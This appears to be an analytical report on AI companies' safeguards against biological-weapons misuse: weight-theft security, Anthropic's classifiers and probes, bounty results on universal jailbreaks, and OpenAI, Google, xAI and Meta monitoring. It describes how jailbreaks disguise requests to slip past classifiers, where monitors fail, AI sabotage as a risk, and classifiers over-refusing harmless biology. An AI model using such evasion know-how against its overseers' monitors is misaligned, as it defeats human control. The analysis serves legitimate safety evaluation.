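The most unusual control is a limit on outgoing bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It takes advantage of the fact that the weights of a large model are an enormous file. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they take up 1 terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, and that a thief who has broken in can send out 10 billion bits per second. The time needed is the size divided by the rate:

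8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

If the company caps outgoing traffic at 5 million bits per second, the same theft takes much longer:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18 and a half days

The cap gives the company time to notice the theft, though it does not prevent it. If security staff spot the unusual traffic after three days, the thief has about a sixth of the file, which is unlikely to be of much use. The thief could save time by compressing the weights or sending them out through several routes at once. The cap therefore has to apply to the total traffic across all routes, while leaving room for legitimate use. Answers to customers need little bandwidth, because a paragraph of text is only a few thousand bits, but engineers moving large files need far more.

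At the launch, Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed, so it was not claiming that theft would already take weeks, as in this example. A more immediate benefit was that the work forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and it regards the limits as a step towards that.

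Anthropic reported the share of its staff working on security, but not what the protections cost. It had expected ASL-3 to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security. At the launch, Anthropic put the share at 5.2%, including people in related roles, just above the bottom of that range. A year earlier, it had put the share at around 8% and expected it to grow. The company was hiring quickly, so the number of security staff may have risen even as their share fell.

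Outsiders can do little to check the controls. External auditors reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also holds several standard security certificates, but they cover security in general, not the protection of model weights specifically. Anthropic's list of remaining work starts with reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some of the controls evidently had gaps when they took effect.

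### Which attackers the standard covers

ASL-3 should protect the model's weights from political hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees with no access to the systems that process the weights. It should also protect them from state hackers who use known techniques against many targets at once.

The standard does not cover attacks by states that target Anthropic in particular, or by about ten other groups with the resources or backing of a state that can break in through software flaws nobody has yet fixed. Anthropic reasons that a model at this level would add little to what such attackers can already do. That makes sense for a government that already employs weapons scientists and would gain little from a model that helps beginners. But a state might steal the model for commercial reasons and then lose control of it, and Greenblatt argues that a model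 stolen for any reason could spread widely.

The protections against misuse have limits too. The policy required Anthropic to make the model "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. The company concentrated on amateurs who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it accepts that its protection is weaker where a little help is enough. Anthropic, which both wrote the standard and decided that it had met it, also accepts that other people might read the requirement more strictly.

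### The narrower rule on insiders

Anthropic had changed the list of attackers on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees secretly working for a government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". The second term is misleading because it covers anyone who has continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. On its website, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision".

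Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, objected to the change the day after the launch. He welcomed the protections but wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. He did not accept that the change was minor, since nobody outside the company knew how many employees had this kind of access, and it could be a large share of the technical staff. The change could also weaken the defence against outsiders, because criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account.

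Two-party authorization partly addresses this last point, since it protects against an employee or a hacker misusing a single account. By narrowing the rule, Anthropic changed what it had promised to defend against, but that doesn't mean it removed any defences. It said at the launch that it would keep working to address more sophisticated insider threats.

More seriously, Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy. The company needed ASL-3 security as soon as it found it could not rule out the threshold. If its security met only the new rule, it may have fallen short of the old one until 14 May. He had no proof and conceded that temporary measures might have filled the gap. His main complaint was that outsiders could not find out whether Anthropic had complied.

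Anthropic defended the change mainly by arguing that few employees could steal the weights anyway, but this addressed only the danger from weapons. ASL-3 security was also the standard for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic argued that the danger from those models was generally that the AI itself would sabotage the company from inside, which had little to do with theft. Greenblatt disagreed, because a less careful developer could use such a stolen model to speed up its own research.

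Although he thought Anthropic had weakened its own standard, he still thought most other companies had worse policies. He considered OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about as likely as Opus 4 to exceed the threshold, and thought they had much weaker protections.

### The promise to define ASL-4 first

The other criticism concerned Anthropic's September 2023 promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on", which was meant to ensure that the company knew what the next danger would look like before it got close. On the day of the launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having kept this promise.

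Anthropic had dropped the commitment on 31 March 2025. In the change log at the end of the policy, it wrote that it had decided "not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous abilities do not arrive neatly grouped into levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its website, where more people would look, Anthropic listed the new promise among "minor updates" and did not mention that it replaced an old one.

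A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the revision of October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. This was true, since the policy described a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Lovely replied that the company had also promised to define the tests that would give warning of such a model, and had not done so. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that changes had to go through a set process that included the board.

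The missing tests mattered because Anthropic had to rule out ASL-4 before it could release Opus 4. Anthropic calls its work on that level "still preliminary", and some of its evidence was weak. One set of biology questions had no clear pass mark. Some of the computational tasks had leaked, so models could find the answers in published papers. Otherwise, Anthropic relied largely on a single expert, who questioned Opus 4 for two days and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic was probably right that the model was far from the higher threshold, because it failed most of the tasks and had improved little on them. But a company that chooses its tests after it has built a model can more easily choose ones the model will pass, a risk the original promise would have guarded against.

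### What became of the standard

Anthropic released an updated version of the model, Claude Opus 4.1, in August 2025. By then the company was focusing on the next level, ASL-4, and its *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists tests to rule out ASL-4 first, followed by some additional automated tests for ASL-3. For a later model, Anthropic ran a virology uplift trial aimed at ASL-4 and had CAISI, the US government body that tests frontier models, look for dangerous abilities at that level.

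In May 2025 Anthropic said it would describe the ASL-4 protections in a future update to the policy. The next version, the February 2026 rewrite, moved the notes on the levels to an appendix. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, says that this was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new rules. It describes less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a particular threshold and more on overall risk. This may suit the evidence better, given how unclear the results for Opus 4 were. But the old rule required Anthropic to act when a result was unclear, while an overall judgement gives the people making it more discretion.

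## Anthropic's classifiers against biological misuse

Outsiders know much more about the classifiers in Anthropic's ASL-3 protections than about its security controls, because the company has published two technical papers on the classifiers and paid people to attack them. In the first paper, from early 2025, Anthropic estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model. In the second, a year later, it estimated that a new design added about 1%.

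The classifiers are a second barrier because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of writing a request that get around a model's safety training. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, each of which can get a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field. A beginner trying to make a weapon would need correct answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would be of limited use.

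Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, illustrate this with a simple model. An attacker must complete several steps in a row, and has a 95% chance of completing each one with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. Going by their most successful tester, they assume that someone facing the classifiers gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one 40% of the time. The chance of completing a step is then

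0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a ten-step project, the attacker's chance of success falls from about 60% (0.95 to the power of ten) to about 7%. For a two-step project, it falls only from 90% to 59%. The model is crude, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, partly because a real attacker who fails at a step can ask again. But it shows why the classifiers protect less well against an attacker who needs only a little help.

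### Rules, synthetic data and two classifiers

Each classifier is a language model, usually a small one, that Anthropic trains to tell forbidden content from permitted content. Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of both kinds. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with making or obtaining the most tightly controlled chemicals, and permits high-school chemistry, cooking and the properties of cleaning products. Without the permitted content, a classifier would block far too many harmless questions about chemistry.

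Anthropic then has a language model without safety training write questions and answers on the listed topics. Other programs translate and reword these examples, and disguise some of them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. Contractors supply ordinary harmless questions. Because a model wrote most of the examples, Anthropic can respond to a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples, which is much faster than collecting real ones.

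The original design used two classifiers. One checked the user's message before the model answered. The other ran as the model wrote its answer, estimating after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set limit, the system cut the answer off. A lower limit stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers, so judging a classifier requires knowing both how well it stops attacks and what share of ordinary requests it refuses.

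### How the original classifiers held up

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards.

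None of the participants' 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions. One seemed to, but a software fault had let users receive more text after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a range from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic cites more than 3,000 hours. The estimate relies partly on participants' own accounts of their time.

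The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The bounty therefore showed that classifiers could withstand a long attack if Anthropic ignored the inconvenience to users, but not whether a version that customers would tolerate could do the same.

Anthropic next built a more practical version, with smaller models and a longer list of permitted topics. In the main published tests, it covered only chemical weapons. Of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, according to Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The test set included many of the most effective known attacks and left out any that failed even against a model without safety training, so the 86% is not the success rate of a typical jailbreak.

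This version raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. But when the researchers applied the improved method to the broader rules from the bounty, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. That figure is probably a better guide to how much protection against biological weapons would have inconvenienced users at the time.

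The 23.7% increase in computing costs also comes from the chemical-weapons version. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from Anthropic's prices per token and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges. On average, the model received about 19,300 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and generated about 600. The two classifiers were the same size, so roughly 97% of the extra cost came from processing the input a second time, which a cheaper system would have to avoid.

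In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

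The participants had an easier task than a real attacker would. They learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could fix weaknesses as they appeared.

Willison (2025), a programmer and widely read blogger, was disappointed that the earlier bounty asked only for a single universal jailbreak, because he thought a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The ten-step example partly answers this objection, since occasional successes do not get an attacker through a long project. The objection is stronger for shorter projects and for attackers who already have most of the knowledge they need.

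### Checking the question and answer together

Later attacks exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for requests and answers by disguising the meaning of one or the other so that neither looked harmful on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find other disguises that did less damage to the model's answers.

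Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with the question that produced it. In new bounty tests, people found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as with separate classifiers for questions and answers. But the exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, because a larger model had to check the answers too.

The researchers used less computing power by dividing the work into two stages. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decided whether to block them. Flagging many harmless exchanges was acceptable at the first stage, because a false alarm there used some extra computing power but did not interrupt the user.

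In the final design, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works out what to write next. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training, and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Here the *a*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. A high score means the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges in the training data. The model already computes the activations, so the probe does not have to process the input again and adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one of Google's open models, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

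Two adjustments made the probe more reliable. The first averages its scores over neighbouring tokens (16 in training), so that a single odd word does not trigger it. The second deals with harmful exchanges that begin innocently. Each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the probe to give innocent openings high scores. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, which meant that training barely penalised the probe for giving an innocent opening a low score.

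When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a stronger classifier checks the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Combining them works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

### How two stages save money

The running cost of a two-stage system is

cost = *C*₁ + *p* × *C*₂

where *C*₁ is the cost of running the first stage on all traffic, *p* is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on, and *C*₂ is what the second stage would cost if it checked everything.

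Cunningham and colleagues set the cost of the original two-classifier design at 100. On that scale, their first two-stage system cost 27.8. Its small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so

27.8 = *C*₁ + 0.10 × 3*C*₁ = 1.3 × *C*₁

This makes *C*₁ about 21.4 and *C*₂ about 64. The first stage accounted for 77% of the total, so it was the obvious place to look for further savings. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic:

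cost = 0 + 0.055 × 64 = 3.5

This matches the paper's figure. Nearly all of the remaining cost depends on how much traffic the probe flags as suspicious. If a group of customers wrote mostly about biology and the probe flagged 30% of their traffic, the cost for that group would be about 19.

The paper compares four systems:

| System | Running cost (original design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
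|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

### What the percentages are measured against

Anthropic's claimed 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four systems (150 ÷ 3.5 is about 43). The original design used about 29 times as much compute as the final system, and the first two-stage system used about 8 times as much.

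The 1% figure is an estimate, from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, of how much the system would add to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The earlier 23.7% was a share of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much cheaper model. The two figures are not directly comparable because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. Anthropic tested the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also cheaper than Opus 4, but did not publish the added cost for that model.

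The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, in which the system scored real conversations without affecting them. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the earlier figure of 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the original design again, it refused 0.073% of traffic. On that comparison the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Some of the refused requests may also have been harmful, so 0.05% may overstate how often the system blocks harmless requests.

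Suppose a company handles a million one-question conversations. At a 0.05% refusal rate, the system would refuse 500 of them. The 2025 estimate would mean 3,800 extra refusals, and the prototype would have refused 440,000. If the company spends $1 billion a year running its models, a 23.7% overhead costs $237 million and a 1% overhead costs $10 million. A company might do without classifiers to save $237 million, but $10 million is unlikely to determine whether it makes a profit.

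These averages don't show how unevenly the refusals are distributed. If 10,000 of the million conversations came from biologists and included all 500 refusals, biologists would be refused in 5% of their conversations and other users in none. The actual distribution is unknown, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

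### Costs outside computing

Anthropic blocked far more biology questions than before when it released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, in 2026. It had concluded that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch and sent them to a less capable model.

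The classifier sometimes flagged harmless messages. Silicon Canals reports that journalists who asked what mitochondria are got an answer from the weaker model. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, found that the classifier could block a session whose only message was "Hello". Some users' sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

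In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and reported that, by its own measurement, the number of biology questions going to the weaker model had fallen by about 85%. Fable 5 still did not answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that this made it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The figures of 1% of computing power and one request in 2,000 therefore greatly understate the classifiers' effect on people in those fields.

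Under ASL-3, Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers' restrictions on answers after staff have checked that their organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its information secure. It later set up a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards. Vetting takes staff time and favours researchers at established institutions. The exemptions also create a weakness, since someone who took over an exempt account would face fewer barriers.

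Other users face smaller burdens. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that everyone who uses Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The classifiers also make independent testing harder. In some of Anthropic's software, testers had to search the logs to find out whether Fable 5 or the weaker model had answered a question.

Anthropic has not said how many people work on the classifiers. The first paper has more than 40 authors and the second nearly 30, almost all of them at Anthropic, though many contributed only part of their time. The company also pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen passwords, and it needs staff who can respond to what they find. The bounties it pays attackers are a minor expense by comparison. The first cost $95,000, including small payments for surveys.

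### What the red-teaming does and doesn't show

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, defined as a method that gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nobody got all eight answers at that level, so Anthropic wrote that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak.

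This result is encouraging, but the test was too small to prove much. In the comparison tests, participants made 695,000 attempts against the original design and found 13 serious weaknesses. Four of these were universal jailbreaks, which got the system to answer all eight questions. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about one universal jailbreak on average. If such discoveries happen at random, a system no better than the original would still get through a test of that size without one about a third of the time. The tests also used different questions and rewards. Later participants could earn more and had sample questions to practise on, so the newer result is probably somewhat stronger than it looks from the raw numbers.

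Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts against the first two-stage system, which protected Claude Opus 4 in its tests, and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty is therefore weak evidence that the most skilled attackers would also fail. Participants found none in the final system's bounty either. That system may be harder to break, but its bounty result cannot establish that.

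Around the launch of Opus 4, a researcher in Anthropic's bounty programme reported a universal jailbreak, which the company fixed, and received $25,000, according to Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Another participant later found a universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier protecting Opus 4 after about 100 hours of work. Anthropic still pays for reports of universal jailbreaks in its deployed models, and government institutes have also tested versions of the classifiers.

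There is therefore good evidence that classifiers make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, but only weak evidence that they make them impossible. The extra work is useful because someone who spends 100 hours attacking a public product is likely to trigger the classifiers many times, and Time reports that Anthropic removes users who persistently try to jailbreak its models. A method that an expert has already found is more dangerous, because a beginner could copy it in minutes. The protection that classifiers give in practice depends heavily on how soon Anthropic learns of such a method and blocks it.

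Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explains that the classifiers aim to prevent "extended, end-to-end" work on weapons and are not intended to block general science or commonly available information. Fable 5's much broader classifier is an exception. Even a perfect classifier would not prevent misuse of a model that another company offers without one.

Skilled scientists with a plausible reason for their questions are a harder problem. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked accounts used for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon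 research* reports that one case involved research into bird flu and another involved a researcher compiling an atlas of venom toxins.

Anthropic does not know whether any of these people wanted to make a weapon, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon, and a single exchange may not reveal which. Investigators could look at who the users were and what they did over time. These cases suggest that classifiers need support from human investigators, and that some users got help from Claude before anyone stopped them.

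### Whether a cheap safeguard is still a signal

A safeguard that uses about 1% of computing power and blocks one request in 2,000 is almost as easy for a careless company to adopt as for a careful one, so adopting it is only weak evidence of care. Anthropic has also published much of the method, so a rival can copy it without repeating all the research. Anthropic's use of classifiers was stronger evidence in May 2025, when it activated them for Opus 4 and its published estimate of the computing overhead was still 23.7%.

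The fall in cost is still good for safety because it reduces the temptation to skip the safeguard in the two-company game. If skipping it saves $10 million instead of $237 million, even a company that cares little about its reputation may decide the saving is not worth the risk of a scandal. Cheaper classifiers are also more likely to spread across the industry, although their spread would be weaker evidence that companies had become more careful.

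Classifiers strict enough to stop determined attackers are still expensive, because they also turn away some paying customers. A company can instead set the threshold for blocking requests so high that its classifier almost never blocks anyone, and still truthfully announce that it has one. Outsiders can find out which kind a company has by sending the model harmless questions and hiring experts to attack it. They would have to keep checking, because the company can change the threshold at any time without telling anyone.

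Fable 5 is the clearest case of Anthropic accepting this kind of drawback, since the company knowingly annoyed customers and made its best model useless to professional biologists. But Anthropic also says the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Blocking biology let it sell Fable 5 to everyone else in the meantime. A company worried mainly about its rivals might well have made the same choice, because a delay would have reduced its sales in every field.

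## Biological safeguards at OpenAI, Google and other developers

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wrote that this was the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk.

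OpenAI's reason was similar to Anthropic's. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". But OpenAI's earlier models had come close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across it. This reasoning is sensible, but it also lends some support to Greenblatt's complaint in May that OpenAI's o3 was too weakly protected.

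The model did worse than the median scientist with a doctorate on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version without safety training. They rated its knowledge as roughly equal to a specialist's, but found mistakes that could set someone with some experience back by months. They expected the model to be most useful to people with laboratory experience, such as graduate students.

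### How OpenAI's monitors work

OpenAI trained the model to refuse any request for help with weapons and to give only general answers about research that could help make either medicines or weapons. The model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, leaving the monitors to handle the rest.

A fast topic classifier first decides whether a message, a call to an outside tool or an answer concerns biology. In OpenAI's tests, it caught 96.0% of biology-related content (its recall), and 73.7% of the content it flagged was about biology (its precision). Out of 1,000 messages about biology, it would therefore pass on 960, along with about 340 messages about other topics. As in Anthropic's two-stage design, a false alarm at this stage does little harm.

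A second model, the reasoning monitor, then checks whether the content falls into a forbidden category and whether the user may see it. OpenAI tested it on hard cases, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. In this test, its recall was 83.8% and its precision 64.7%, so about a third of what it flagged was acceptable under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI accepts that the system will sometimes block safe requests.

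A rough calculation shows how the layers work together. The model gives an unsafe answer to 12.1% of the difficult prompts. If the layers fail independently, the two monitors catch 0.96 × 0.838, or about 80%, of those answers. The share that reaches the user is

0.121 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.024

Someone who tried 30 such prompts would have about an even chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The true chance could be higher or lower, because the percentages come from different tests and a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. But a persistent attacker will probably get an unsafe answer eventually, so it matters whether OpenAI notices the failed attempts.

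OpenAI's account review uses automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, to look for users who seem to be trying to make a weapon. The company bans these users, tries to stop them from returning under other names and may report extreme cases to the police. OpenAI tested the process on two days of red-team traffic. The system queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This was a fairly easy test because red-teamers ask for dangerous material far more often than ordinary users do.

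Attackers also tested the safeguards directly:

- Sixteen red-teamers with biosafety-related doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. In each of those cases OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided that its policy allowed the content.
- FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the model and found three ways past some of the defences but not all of them. It thought the model more resistant than others it had tested, but warned that the heavy reliance on monitoring could be a single point of failure.
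- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them all. The institute could read the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy, which would make attacks easier to find than they would be for an ordinary user.

OpenAI concedes that somebody may discover a new universal jailbreak after release, and it pays selected researchers to look for one.

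Outside opinion was divided. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praises OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. A critic complains in *ChatGPT Agent* that OpenAI did not say whether it had the security controls its framework requires for a model rated High, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the newsletter Transformer's remark that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

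### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind took a similar step two weeks after OpenAI. Its "early warning" tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main evidence came from 15 experts, eight of them from inside the company, who judged that the model helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of an attack. The company had not established whether the model had reached the threshold, but released it with extra safeguards as a precaution.

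The safeguards include measures to stop dangerous answers, limits on how much each person can use the model, and a monitoring system that flags suspicious conversations for human reviewers. Because the monitoring runs after the conversation, it can use slower and more powerful methods, but it cannot stop an answer the user has already read. Google DeepMind protects the model's weights to RAND Security Level 2, two levels below the one Anthropic once planned to reach for later models.

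Google DeepMind gives no figures for how often its safeguards stop an attack. A critic writes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that OpenAI and especially Anthropic published decent evidence that their safeguards are robust, but that Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its own.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described filters on users' requests, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) specified in November that they reject requests involving biological and chemical weapons. Such filters can miss a disguised question, the problem that led Anthropic to check questions and answers together. The critic who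 compared the companies adds that xAI had not explained what its filters were or how well they worked.

By 2026 xAI was relying more on the model's own judgement about what to refuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) explains that the company first trains the model on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards*, by the biology software company LatchBio, found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself rather than a separate block. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 was the only system in LatchBio's tests to score above 50% both at refusing disguised hazardous tasks and at completing routine biological work. A model that understands the purpose of a task may well inconvenience fewer biologists than a topic filter does, but a company that relies on this alone has little other protection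 if a jailbreak gets past the training.

Meta followed in April 2026 with Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Meta trains and tests its system to refuse dangerous requests and monitors users over long periods, but it keeps most of the details secret. It did publish a comparison of refusal rates on two tests. One, BioTIER, contains 501 prompts about dangerous biology. The other contains 63 virology questions that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio thinks a model should refuse.

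| System | Refused on BioTIER | Refused on the virology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI (Muse Spark with safeguards) | 98.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | 21.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) | 13.3% | 0% |

Meta ran the comparison itself, and it tested its own finished product against rival models accessed through their APIs, without any extra protections in the rivals' own apps. The companies also differ in which requests they choose to refuse, so a low refusal rate on the virology questions may reflect a decision to serve biologists. Refusing probably had fewer drawbacks for Meta, which offered Muse Spark only through its own assistant and so had no outside developers building biology tools on it.

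### How quickly the companies followed

| Company | Date and model | Time after Anthropic | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | – | Could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold |
| OpenAI | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent | 8 weeks | No definitive evidence, but repeated improvements had brought its models close |
| Google DeepMind | 1 August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 weeks | The model set off an early warning, and the company needed more study |
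| xAI | By 19 September 2025, Grok 4 Fast | Within 4 months | Without safeguards, advanced models could make such weapons easier to develop |
| Meta | April 2026, Muse Spark | 11 months | Could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack |

xAI's reason is a general one from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it published in December, and not a finding about Grok 4 Fast.

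The dates are consistent with a race to the top, but it seems more likely that the leading companies' models reached similar abilities at about the same time and that each company already had a framework setting out what to do. Eight weeks is too short to design, build and test a system like OpenAI's, and OpenAI traces its work on these risks back more than a year. OpenAI was also using a two-stage monitor about half a year before Anthropic published its own two-stage design. Anthropic's example may have made it harder for OpenAI and Google DeepMind to treat an unclear result as a pass, but neither company gives that as a reason for its safeguards.

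OpenAI and Meta kept the safeguards for later models. OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry too, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an approach similar to the one it took for earlier models in the series. Meta again could not rule out high risk without safeguards and applied the same ones as before, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*.

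### Models with published weights

None of these monitors can protect a model once its developer has published the weights, because anyone can then run it without the classifiers. The developer cannot review conversations or ban users, and it cannot recall copies of the model if someone finds a new jailbreak.

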